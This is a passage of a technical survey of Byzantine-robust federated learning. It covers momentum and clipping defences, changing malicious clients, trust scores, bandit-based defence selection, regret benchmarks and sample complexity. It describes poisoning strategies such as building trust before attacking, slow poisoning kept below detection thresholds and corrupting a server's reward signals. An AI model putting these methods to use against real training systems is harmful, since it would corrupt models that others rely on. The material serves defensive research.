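Here |m − v| is the distance between a client's momentum and v, and τ is the largest distance the server allows before clipping. Suppose v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3. Four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious one sends −1.0. The honest clients' differences from v cancel, and the server clips the malicious difference from −2.0 to −0.3. The new aggregate is 1.0 − 0.3/5 = 0.94, compared with 0.6 for the plain mean. If the clients send the same values in every round, the aggregate settles at 0.925, where the honest differences sum to 0.3 and cancel the attacker's −0.3, so clipping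 limits the bias but doesn't remove it. Momentum also helps because it brings honest clients closer together, which lets the server use a smaller τ.

With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient, which measures how far the model is from a point where training can no longer improve it, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients. Its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, so at 10% the aggregate's squared error could be 400 times the typical squared distance between honest updates. This bound, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten, is too loose to predict much about a real training run. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the "little is enough" attack significantly lowered the accuracy of every rule they tested without momentum. With momentum, centred clipping nearly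 matched its accuracy without an attack, even though five of the clients (20%) were malicious, twice the share that the proof covers.

The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. But updates from a rare-disease hospital also have a constant bias, and momentum makes them stand out as clearly as an attacker's. Centred clipping at least shortens these updates rather than discarding them. Momentum also helps little with a phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds, because its last gradient was computed on a very different model. The method is much better suited to organisations that take part in every round.

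Attackers can use the server's memory as well. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) point out that a client who knows the learning rate can work out the previous aggregate by dividing the difference between two successive global models by that rate. Their attack builds malicious updates around this aggregate to escape clipping. They report that it reduced test accuracy by up to 33% under centred clipping and other robust rules. However, their attacker also knows the honest clients' data, which few real attackers would.

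### When the malicious clients change

A client's record helps only if the client keeps behaving the same way. If an attacker could control a different tenth of the clients in every round, even a complete record would not distinguish the two cases in the example above. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their impossibility result then applies to every method, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance. This keeps out fake accounts but does not stop an attacker who takes over different genuine devices, or a client that alternates between honest and malicious behaviour.

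Memory can make matters worse. If poisoned gradients have entered a client's momentum, the client keeps sending part of them after it has recovered. With β = 0.9, the poison fades at the same rate as the error in the one-parameter example, but with β = 0.99, a tenth of it remains after about 230 rounds.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, measured this effect on MNIST with 17 clients, eight of them malicious, and a trimmed mean. They picked a new malicious group at random every K rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, which is about the length of its memory, while β = 0.9 performed well at K = 20. They also designed an attack that defeats momentum by changing the malicious group in only about √T of T rounds.

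### DynaBRO: averaging within a round

Dorfman and colleagues propose a method called DynaBRO, which reduces noise within each round instead of across rounds. Each client could simply average hundreds of gradients for the current model, but that would take far too much computation. DynaBRO gets the same result on average for much less:

1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
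2. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients for the same global model, using different samples of its data.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to one gradient per client, to each client's average over half of its gradients, and to each client's average over all of them. Call the results A₀, A(J − 1) and A(J).
4. It updates the model with A₀ + 2ᴶ × [A(J) − A(J − 1)].

The server draws a given J with probability 1/2ᴶ and multiplies the correction by 2ᴶ to compensate. The expected update is therefore A₀ + [A(1) − A₀] + [A(2) − A(1)] and so on, where all terms cancel except the highest level. The server leaves out the correction when 2ᴶ exceeds the total number of rounds. In a run of 500 rounds, the highest level is 8, so the expected update is as good as if each client had averaged 256 gradients. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that each client has to compute at most 13 gradients per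 round on average.

However, individual updates become noisier, because in about one round in 256 the server multiplies the difference between A(J) and A(J − 1) by 256. This would also magnify the damage if a client turned malicious partway through a round. DynaBRO therefore has a fail-safe filter, which drops the correction and uses A₀ alone if the difference is larger than noise from honest clients could explain.

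Let S be the number of rounds, out of T, in which the malicious group changes during the round. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average squared gradient is at most proportional to

V × √(LDγ/T) + V²γ × S/T

Here V is the largest possible error of one gradient, L limits how fast gradients change, D is the initial loss minus its minimum, and γ depends on the robust rule and the number of clients. If S is on the order of √T, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and DynaBRO converges about as fast as if the group never changed. With more changes, the error grows in proportion to S. In a run of 10,000 rounds, S/T is 0.01 if the group changes in 100 rounds and 0.1 if it changes in 1,000. If the group changes in a fixed share of rounds, longer training does not eliminate this part of the bound.

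Changes in which clients are malicious do no harm if they happen between rounds, because DynaBRO keeps no client's history from one round to the next. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because in DynaBRO's setting each client computes several gradients per round and is either honest or malicious for all of them.

The bound describes how the error scales, not its size. With 25 clients and 10,000 rounds, the full formula allows 100 changing rounds to add more than 200 × V²γ to the error. The theory also assumes that all clients draw on the same data, that fewer than half are malicious at any time, and that the server knows V. A variant works without knowledge of the share of malicious clients, but it tolerates fewer changes.

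Dorfman and colleagues left the fail-safe filter out of their experiments, so the results do not test the part of DynaBRO that handles changes within a round. On MNIST, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable however often the malicious group changed. On CIFAR-10, clients turned malicious at random for a fixed period. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about a tenth of the clients were malicious at a time, but DynaBRO did much better when the share averaged about a third and sometimes exceeded half.

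### Earning trust before attacking

Many defences score each client on its past conduct, as MAB-RFL does with its two counts. After 50 good rounds, a client's counts are 51 benign and 1 malicious, so its score, the benign share, is 0.98. One detected attack lowers the score only to 0.96, and it takes 50 detected attacks in total to bring the score down to 1/2, where a newcomer starts.

How much this helps an attacker depends on what the score controls. MAB-RFL discards a rejected update regardless of the client's record, so a high score only gives the client more chances to get past the detectors. A server that weights updates by score would give this client's first poisoned updates almost full weight, even if it detected that every one was poisoned.

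The server can discount old evidence by multiplying all past observations by a number below 1 each round. The table shows how many detected attacks then cancel 50 good rounds.

| Discount factor per round | Detected attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 |
| 0.98 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

Discounting reduces the weight of past attacks as quickly as that of past good behaviour. With a factor of 0.9, seven good rounds cancel 50 bad ones, so a client can attack, behave well briefly and attack again. A client that alternates between good and bad rounds keeps a score near 1/2 at any discount factor.

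The server can avoid this by penalising a bad round more heavily than it rewards a good one. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) describes ZTA-FL, a system that does this for industrial devices jointly training a model to detect network intrusions. A device's trust score, which is at most 1, rises by 0.02 after a good round and halves after a detected offence. A device with a score below 0.6 goes into quarantine. Half of a perfect score is only 0.5, so a single detected offence is enough to quarantine any device, however well it behaved before.

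Strict penalties also affect honest clients. In ZTA-FL, a quarantined device must pass five checks of its identity and software, one per round, before it can return. When each device held only one class of data, the detector wrongly flagged 8.2% of honest devices. If that rate applies in every round, an honest device would be flagged about once in every 12 rounds it takes part in and spend nearly 30% of its time in quarantine. The checks don't cover the device's training data, and a returning device starts again at 0.65, so an attacker can go back to poisoning after each quarantine.

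### Poisoning that stays below the threshold

A harsh penalty has no effect if the detector misses the attack. ZTA-FL's detector uses a method called SHAP to measure how much each input feature contributes to a client's model, then compares the result with a reference. It rejects a client whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work against an attacker who spreads the poisoning over 50 or more rounds and keeps its strength below 0.1 per round. Such an attack lowered accuracy by 7.3% after 50 rounds. They call the problem open, and their admission deserves more weight than a rival's criticism would because it counts against their own system.

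They suggest adding up each client's changes in SHAP values over time. In preliminary tests, this caught slow poisoning after about 20 rounds, but with more false positives. It works for the same reason momentum does. Over k rounds, a constant bias adds up to k times its size, while independent noise grows only with √k. A bias of 0.45 standard deviations per round therefore reaches two standard deviations of the accumulated noise after about 20 rounds. But an honest client with unusual data may also drift steadily, which probably explains some of the false positives.

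*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends against clients that switch between honest and poisoned updates to gain trust. It keeps no trust scores, so these clients gain nothing by switching. Instead, the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In every round, it reduces all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, then uses the distance between two of the known honest clients' updates to set how close together updates must lie to form a cluster. The server keeps the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest one if they lie outside every cluster. A small neural network helps it recover honest updates just outside that cluster.

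The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients chose at random each round whether to behave honestly or use the "little is enough" attack. FLGuardian clusters the updates of each network layer separately.

| Defence | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 80.4% | 16.6% |
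| EnCAgg | 81.0% | 80.7% |

EnCAgg lost less than one point of accuracy compared with its result without an attack. Much of its advantage when 60% of clients are attackers must come from knowing some honest clients, since Krum and FLGuardian rely on an honest majority. By Zhang and colleagues' description, none of the rival defences builds up trust over time either. The experiment therefore shows how the defences cope with a changing number of attackers, but does not measure how much an attacker gains by earning trust first.

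They also tested an attacker who knows the rule and the honest updates. This attacker keeps its updates close to honest ones in the two dimensions the server examines and puts the poison in the others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, where no other defence exceeded 76.1%. This is good evidence that EnCAgg can resist a strong attack, but a push small enough to stay inside the honest cluster still gets through in every round. The server also keeps no record that would reveal a repeated push in the same direction, which is how PoisonedFL does its damage.

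### Clients that imitate honest ones

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, which keeps a weight for each client from round to round. In every round, the server computes a trial model with the current weights and sends it to the clients, which return their losses and gradients. A client's weight rises if its gradient for the trial model agrees with the weighted average of the clients' gradients, while a higher reported loss lowers it. The server then sets the lowest weights to zero and caps the rest.

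A strategic client can try to keep its weight by imitating honest clients. Parsa and colleagues find that an imitator that sends gradients in a harmful direction loses weight more slowly than an open attacker. A client whose gradients stay aligned with the honest ones does little harm, so the remaining risk is the damage a harmful imitator does before it loses its weight.

The cap limits each client's weight, but a large group of attackers can still hold most of the total. Suppose 80 of 200 clients are malicious and the cap is 1/120, so that the 120 honest clients could hold all the weight between them. A single attacker can then raise its weight from 0.5% to at most 0.83%, but 80 attackers at the cap would together hold two thirds of the total. Clients also report their own losses, so a malicious client can understate its loss. The server can reject suspiciously low values, but not ones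 that are only slightly too low.

An attacker may gain more from waiting than from imitation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the weights typically settled within 20 rounds, and the convergence proof requires weight changes to shrink towards zero. If a server meets that requirement, a client that behaves honestly for 200 rounds and then attacks will lose its weight much more slowly than one that attacks from the start.

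### Steering a bandit learner

If a server learns from rewards which rule to use, an attacker can mislead it by changing those rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) prove that an attacker can make any no-regret bandit learner choose a target arm in almost every round. "No-regret" means that the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed arm. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the attack is measured by how much it changes each observed loss.

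The simplest version of the attack works if the target arm's loss always stays clearly below 1. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker raises the observed loss to 1, but it leaves the target arm's loss alone. The target now looks best, so a no-regret learner soon chooses it almost all the time, and the attacker alters losses only in the few remaining rounds. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so does the total amount the attacker adds to the losses. A learner with lower regret is therefore easier to steer, because it abandons the other arms sooner.

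If the target arm's loss can reach 1, the attacker must sometimes lower it slightly, and the total attack cost over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4) for the same learner. Ignoring constants, the total is 106 for 500 rounds and 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, so the cost per round falls from 0.21 to 0.10. The attacker needs to know how fast the learner's regret can grow, but not which algorithm the learner uses.

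Most of the other assumptions do not hold for a federated server:

- The attacker sees which arm the learner chose before changing the loss. A client knows when the server has selected it, but it usually sends its update before the server picks an aggregation rule.
- The attacker can set the observed loss directly. A server that measures accuracy on its own root data leaves the attacker only an indirect influence through the updates, and a robust rule limits that influence. Losses that clients report themselves, as in FedLAW, are much more exposed.
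- The original losses are fixed in advance. In federated learning they depend on the global model, and so on the server's earlier choices.

The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker can steer a federated server with so little effort, but a weaker form of the strategy still works. An attacker can behave honestly while the server uses plain averaging and poison while it uses the median, which makes averaging look better than it is. Suppose averaging has a mean reward of 0.70 over 400 rounds and the median has 0.60, and the attacker then starts poisoning under averaging, cutting the server's reward to 0.10 per round. A server that compares mean rewards over all past rounds would need more than 80 poisoned rounds before it preferred the median. An exploration bonus would shorten this delay, and a sliding window of 20 rounds would reduce it to four or five.

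## Regret: what a defence is compared with

The learners that Ma and Zhou's attacker can steer all have low regret, and most guarantees for adaptive defences are also guarantees of low regret. Regret is how much less reward a learner earns than some benchmark, so the value of a guarantee depends on the benchmark. Under the standard definition, a server can have zero regret and still end up with a ruined model.

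### Linear and sublinear regret

The standard benchmark is the best single option in hindsight. If rₜ(a) is the reward that option a would have earned in round t, and the server chose a₁, a₂, …, a_T, its regret after T rounds is

regret = (highest total of rₜ(a) for any fixed option a) − (total of rₜ(aₜ))

Suppose the trimmed mean would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds, more than any other rule, and the server earned 750. The server's regret is 800 − 750 = 50, or 0.05 per round. Regret is linear if this average shortfall stays at 0.05 however long the server trains, and sublinear if it shrinks towards zero. With sublinear regret, the server in the long run does as well on average as if it had known the best rule from the start.

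| Regret after T rounds | T = 1,000 | Per round | T = 10,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 × T (linear) | 50 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.05 |
| T^(3/4) | 178 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| T^(2/3) | 100 | 0.10 | 464 | 0.05 |
| √T | 32 | 0.03 | 100 | 0.01 |
| ln T | 7 | 0.007 | 9 | 0.001 |

Federated training is often too short for these long-run rates to be much use in comparing defences. A linear regret of 0.05 × T stays below T^(2/3) for the first 8,000 rounds and below T^(3/4) for the first 160,000. Actual bounds also multiply each rate by constants, which can be large.

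### When the benchmark inherits the damage

The formula above assumes that the reward in round t depends only on the choice in round t. If it also depends on earlier choices, the benchmark has to specify which earlier choices it assumes. The standard definition keeps the ones the server actually made:

ordinary regret = highest total, over fixed options a, of rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the server's real choices while the server secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret, which assumes that the server used option a from the first round and that the opponent reacted to that:

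policy regret = highest total, over fixed options a, of rₜ(a, …, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The two-state example from the section on Markov decision processes shows how much this matters. Plain averaging always gives a slightly higher reward than filtering in the current round, but it eventually leaves the model poisoned. The expected figures over 1,000 rounds from a clean start are as follows.

| Defence | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
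|---|---|---|---|
| Always averaging | 356.5 | 0 | 543.5 |
| Always filtering | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The server that always averages has no ordinary regret, because the benchmark is what filtering would have earned in each round with the model as it was, not with a model that earlier filtering had kept clean. The server that always filters has an ordinary regret of 100, because averaging would have earned 0.1 more in every round if it did not affect later rounds. An operator who chose between these two defences by ordinary regret would pick averaging, which earns 543.5 less.

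*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. In this example, constant filtering has no policy regret but has ordinary regret that grows linearly, so the first does not guarantee the second.

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the opponent always makes every action equally bad in the next round. If the algorithm keeps repeating that action, its regret stops growing, because every other action would have done just as badly in each round. A server that lets its model be ruined beyond repair is in much the same position, because no choice of defence would then do better than another.

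### Limits against an opponent with a memory

In this literature, the "opponent" includes everything that makes the current reward depend on earlier choices. In federated learning, that means both an attacker who remembers what the server did and a global model that is still damaged from earlier rounds.

If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with an example that has two options. Any algorithm picks at least one of them with probability 1/2 or more in the first round, and the opponent, who knows the algorithm, targets that option. If the server starts with the targeted option, every later round earns 0 whatever the server does. Otherwise, every later round earns 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the server earns on average at least about 500 less than it would by always using the other option. Its ordinary regret is zero,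 because both options always earn the same after the first round. An early poisoned update that no amount of honest training can repair would have this effect.

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the reward depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. The server groups rounds into blocks of length τ, keeps one option throughout each block, and passes only the block's average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm. If that algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

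τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the bandit's own regret, multiplied by τ because each mistake now lasts a whole block. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the previous option still affects the reward. Longer blocks shrink the second term but raise the first. For a bandit algorithm whose regret grows with √J, the best block length is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret proportional to T^(2/3).

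This guarantee is very weak at the scale of federated training. For three aggregation rules and EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandits with adversarial rewards, the main term of the bound is about 2.8 × (m + 1) × T^(2/3). With m = 44, roughly how long an error lasts in the one-parameter example, the bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until training reaches about two million rounds. Even if m were known and the block length chosen to suit it, the bound would exceed T for roughly the first 7,000 rounds.

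A better algorithm could improve the constants but not, in general, the two-thirds power. This limit holds even for one of the mildest forms of memory, a fixed penalty each time the learner switches options. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why. A learner that sees only the chosen option's reward has to switch to compare options. If it switches about T^(2/3) times, the penalties alone add up to about T^(2/3). If it switches much less often, it can't detect a difference of about T^(−1/3) per round, and so can lose about T^(2/3) in total. Over 1,000 rounds, that means either about 100 switches or an undetected loss of about 0.1 per round. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves the limit, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1. It also extends the limit to Markov decision processes in which an adversary sets the rewards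 and the learner sees only the reward it receives.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settles the logarithmic factor. For K options, a cost of 1 per switch and losses that the adversary fixes in advance, the lowest achievable total of regret and switching costs is, up to a constant factor,

K^(1/3) × (T / ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3)

or T if that is smaller. Keeping one option for each whole block does not achieve this rate. Gan's algorithm instead switches at random moments within a block and gives the most weight to observations close to a switch. Anything that affects both options alike has had little time to change between those observations, so they give a cleaner comparison. A federated server could not safely copy this method, because the rounds just after a switch are the ones in which the old rule's damage distorts the score most. Such a server should give those rounds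 less weight, or ignore them.

Switching costs are less of a problem for a learner that sees every option's reward, since it can compare options without switching. Gan cites algorithms that keep both regret and switching costs near √T in that case. A server that tests every aggregation rule on its own validation data gets this feedback only for the current round. The tests don't show what the model would have become if the server had used another rule for the last 50 rounds.

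### Opponents who respond to a whole policy

A server that plans ahead chooses a policy, so it should be compared with the best fixed policy rather than the best fixed rule. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret for this case. A Markov game is a Markov decision process in which a second player also acts. The learner plays T episodes of H steps, and every episode starts from the same state. The learner announces a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds with a policy that may depend on everything the learner has played so far.

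For a federated server, the most natural episode is a whole training run, because only a new run returns the model to its starting state. T therefore counts training runs, and most operators have very few of these outside a simulator.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora find three barriers to learning:

- **Unlimited memory.** Policy regret can be linear, for the same reason as in the bandit case.
- **A response that changes between episodes.** Even if the opponent ignores the learner entirely, regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In one version of the bound, with A actions per step, it is at least proportional to A^(H/2) × √T. For three rules and ten rounds, that is 243√T.
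- **A fixed but arbitrary response.** Regret can grow with the number of policies, because the opponent's response to one policy may give no information about its response to another, even if the two are nearly identical. With two states, two rules and ten rounds, there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the last barrier remains even if the opponent reveals its strategy after every episode, because policy regret depends on what the opponent would have done against a different policy. Telling the server exactly what the attacker did in each run would therefore not remove this barrier.

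They avoid these barriers by assuming that the opponent has limited memory, does not change how it responds over time, and is "consistent". A consistent opponent acts the same way at a given state and step whenever the learner's recent policies agree at that state and step. The learner can then predict the response to a new policy from responses it has already seen, and policy regret grows only with √T. This does not contradict the T^(2/3) limit, which depends on an adversary that can vary the rewards arbitrarily over time.

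The constants are still very large. For an opponent that responds only to the current policy, the main term is √(H⁵SA²BT), where S is the number of states and B the number of actions open to the opponent. With ten rounds, two states and two actions on each side, this is about 1,265√T. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it falls below the largest possible regret only after 16,000 training runs. If the opponent remembers earlier policies, the bound also gets worse when some states are rarely reached, and it is not known whether this can be avoided.

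Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, but this is convincing only if the opponent is myopic. When an attacker that plans ahead decides in round 50 whether to plant a backdoor, it will care how strictly the server filters in round 200. Two defence policies that agree in round 50 but differ in round 200 can then lead to different attacks in round 50, which violates consistency. Li, Sun and Zheng's attack plans ahead in this way, so the positive result does not cover some of the most dangerous attackers.

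### Regret with Byzantine clients

All the benchmarks so far compare the server with another defence. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, compare the models themselves, and theirs is the regret result closest to federated training under attack. If fₜ(w) is the average loss of model w on the honest clients' data in round t, the regret of a sequence of models w₁, …, w_T is

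regret = total of fₜ(wₜ) − lowest total of fₜ(w) for any fixed model w

This benchmark uses a fixed model that the attacker never altered, so the attack does not make the benchmark worse. The honest clients' data may change from round to round in any way.

Without malicious clients, gradient descent with plain averaging achieves a regret proportional to √T, or to ln T with a shrinking step size. With malicious clients and a robust rule such as the median, trimmed mean or Krum, Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound whose main term is linear:

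(2/μ) × C² × σ² × T

Here σ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and μ measures how sharply the loss function curves upwards. C depends on the aggregation rule and the share of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and strongly convex, and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The paper gives a three-client example in which regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. The model is a single number w. One honest client has the loss ½(w − σ)², which is minimized at w = σ, and the other has ½(w + σ)², which is minimized at w = −σ. The best compromise is w = 0. Suppose training starts at w = σ. The first client's loss is already at its minimum, so it sends σ back, while the second sends something lower. The malicious client also sends σ, so the median the server computes is σ and the model never moves. The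 average loss of the two honest clients is σ² per round, compared with ½σ² at the best compromise. With σ = 1, the regret after 1,000 rounds is 500.

A better aggregation rule can't fully solve this problem. The same three messages would arrive if the second client were malicious and the other two were honest, in which case the best model would be w = σ. A server that can't tell these cases apart has to choose one model for both. Its regret per round is ½w² in the original case and ½(w − σ)² in the other. The larger of the two is smallest at w = σ/2, where both equal σ²/8. With σ = 1, the server's regret over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 125 in one of the two cases. Keeping a record of each client doesn't help, because both cases produce the same messages in every round. The server needs outside information, such as root data or clients it knows to be honest.

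Sublinear regret is possible if the honest clients' losses are independent random draws from one distribution and each client sends a model based on its momentum instead of its latest gradient. Under these conditions, Dong and colleagues prove bounds on expected regret proportional to √T or ln T. Honest clients then differ only by noise, which momentum averages out, so the attacker can deviate less and less without standing out. For regret to be sublinear, the averaging window has to lengthen with the training run, in proportion to √T if the settings stay constant during training. With a fixed window, the bound still has a linear term.

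Two further examples show that the result needs both conditions. The table gives the regret for σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds.

| Honest clients' losses | Latest gradient only | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently different | 500 | 500 |
| Random draws from one distribution | at least 125 | grows with √T or ln T |

In the bottom-left example, each honest client draws one of the two losses at random each round, and the malicious client always sends the higher of the two possible messages. The median is the higher message unless both honest clients send the lower one, so it is too high 75% of the time. This keeps the model at σ/2 on average instead of 0.

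Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in regression experiments on synthetic data, with 30 clients, five of them malicious. When all clients' data followed the same distribution, regret under the sign-flipping attack grew linearly without momentum and sublinearly with it. When the distributions differed between clients, regret grew linearly with or without momentum, and momentum sometimes increased it.

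Linear regret means that a constant gap remains between the model and the best one, not that training fails. According to the formula, halving the disagreement between honest clients cuts the bound on this gap to a quarter. The gap may be negligible when the clients are phones with broadly similar users, but large when they are a rare-disease hospital and a general hospital.

### When the clients' task is itself a bandit problem

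In a federated bandit, the clients jointly learn which action to take, such as which product to recommend. Here the bandit is the task the attacker disrupts, not a method the server uses to choose its defence.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022) study a recommendation service with N devices. In each step, every device picks an item from its own changing list. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the item's d features, with the same unknown weights for all devices. Regret counts only the devices that are not under attack in that step, because the defence cannot control what the others do. If the devices do not communicate, this regret can grow linearly with the number of steps, T.

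In the Byzantine-UCB method, the devices report totals of their observations about once every √T steps. The server combines the reports with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If more than half of the devices stay honest throughout, regret is at most proportional to d × N × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Without attackers, regret usually grows as √T. The extra factor of T^(1/4) arises because the devices' totals drift apart over time. After T steps, the geometric median can differ from the honest average by about √T. To allow for this, each device has to widen the confidence range around its reward estimates by a factor of about T^(1/4), which makes it explore more. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring the other factors, the regret per device is 1,000 instead of 100. It is not known whether T^(3/4) is the best possible rate.

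The server can achieve lower regret if it knows that at most a share α of devices is malicious, where α is no more than 25%. It then applies the geometric median to the averages of small groups, as in bucketing. The regret's dependence on T becomes α^(1/4) × T^(3/4) + √T, which is about 416 for α = 1% and 10,000 steps. This sublinear regret also depends on the assumption by Jadbabaie and colleagues that all honest devices draw their lists from the same distribution in each step.

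Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, allow honest clients to have different average rewards for the same arm. Each client's average differs from the arm's global average by a fixed random amount of typical size σ_c. The clients try every arm and report their averages. The server again averages the reports in groups, takes the median of the averages, and drops arms that are clearly worse than the best.

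Their regret bound grows only with ln T, which looks far better than T^(3/4) or a linear bound. However, it counts only arms that are worse than the best by more than a margin, and it subtracts that margin from the loss. The part of the margin that the server cannot remove is

ω = 8σ_c × √(ln 2) × √((4η − 1) / ((2η − 1)B))

where B is the number of clients per group and η is the minimum share of groups without a malicious client. If 10% of clients are malicious and the groups have three members, η is 0.7 and the margin is about 8.2σ_c.

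Recruiting more clients does not reduce this margin. The groups have to stay small because most large groups would contain a malicious client, and the average of a small group still reflects its members' individual deviations. Longer training does not help either, because these deviations are permanent.

If σ_c is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is about 0.16. A client could then lose 160 over all 1,000 rounds by always using an arm 0.16 worse than the best, and none of that loss would be included in the regret bound. Under the standard definition, this regret would grow linearly with the number of rounds. The logarithmic bound is compatible with Dong and colleagues' result because in both cases permanent differences between honest clients can cause a loss in every round.

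### Learning what to commit to

In a Stackelberg game, a server can calculate the best strategy to commit to only if it knows how the attacker will respond. If it doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, it can try different commitments and observe the responses. Regret then measures how much worse the server does while learning than if it had used the best commitment from the start.

Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning from Acceptance*, apply this idea to the game of coding, in which the server accepts two reports only if they are close enough together. The server does not know how the attacker weighs causing errors against having its reports accepted. In each round, the server announces a threshold x, and the attacker responds in the way that is best for it in that round. If U(x) is the server's expected payoff after this response, its regret is

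regret = total of (highest U − U(xₜ))

The benchmark is the best fixed threshold together with the attacker's response to it. Because the attacker looks only at the current threshold, regret against this benchmark is the same as policy regret.

The server never observes its payoff, because it can't measure the error without knowing the true result of the computation. It sees only whether each pair of reports passes. But it can calculate the largest error the attacker could cause for any threshold and acceptance rate, and a best-responding attacker causes exactly that error. The server therefore estimates the acceptance rate from repeated rounds and uses it to calculate its payoff.

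There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds others as needed. Each threshold it has tried represents the thresholds near it, within a neighbourhood that shrinks as the estimate for that threshold gets more precise. When the neighbourhoods no longer cover the whole range, the algorithm adds a threshold in the gap. In each round, it uses the threshold with the highest upper confidence bound.

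Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most proportional to T^((d + 1)/(d + 2)), where d measures how many clearly different thresholds are nearly optimal. If the payoff falls steeply on both sides of the best threshold, d is 0 and the bound is √T. If the peak is smooth, d is 1/2 and the bound is T^(3/5). For thresholds on a line, d is at most 1, so the bound is never worse than T^(2/3).

In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the algorithm tried 11 thresholds and had a total regret of 8,853. An earlier method, which spent 45,920 rounds testing 14 thresholds and then committed to the best, had a total regret of 14,059. The earlier method was designed to find a good final threshold regardless of losses along the way, so comparing them by total regret favours the new algorithm.

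To convert acceptance rates into payoffs, the server has to know the distribution of honest errors, which is unrealistic when clients hold different data. The proof also assumes a myopic attacker. A patient attacker could give up some fees in the early rounds by sending reports that fail strict thresholds, so that the server learns to use a loose one. The regret bound does not cover this case, because the attacker's reports depend on what it wants the server to learn as well as on the current threshold.

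## What it costs to learn a defence

Regret counts what a server loses while it learns. Sample complexity counts how many observations it needs to reach a given quality, such as an 80% chance of picking out the better of two rules. A federated server can pay for those observations from four budgets:

- **Real training rounds.** Experiments typically have 500 to 1,000, and a server may wait up to ten minutes for its clients in each one.
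- **Simulated rounds.** These put no real model at risk, but they are only as good as the simulator.
- **Trusted data.** The server needs them to score a model, and often to build the simulator.
- **Computing time.** Simulation uses most of it.

A server that is short of one budget can often spend more of another.

### Telling two rules apart

Suppose the median beats averaging by Δ = 0.5 percentage points of accuracy per round, and each round's score varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. A standard statistical test then needs this many rounds with each rule:

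n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the rules are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Here n is about 250 rounds per rule, so comparing two rules takes about 500 rounds. In a 500-round run, the server would get its answer just as training ended.

| Difference per round | Rounds needed per rule |
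|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 251 |
| 1 point | 63 |
| 2 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 3 |

A server with 50 rounds and two rules, or 75 rounds and three, can try each rule 25 times. It can then reliably detect when two rules differ by about 1.6 points or more per round.

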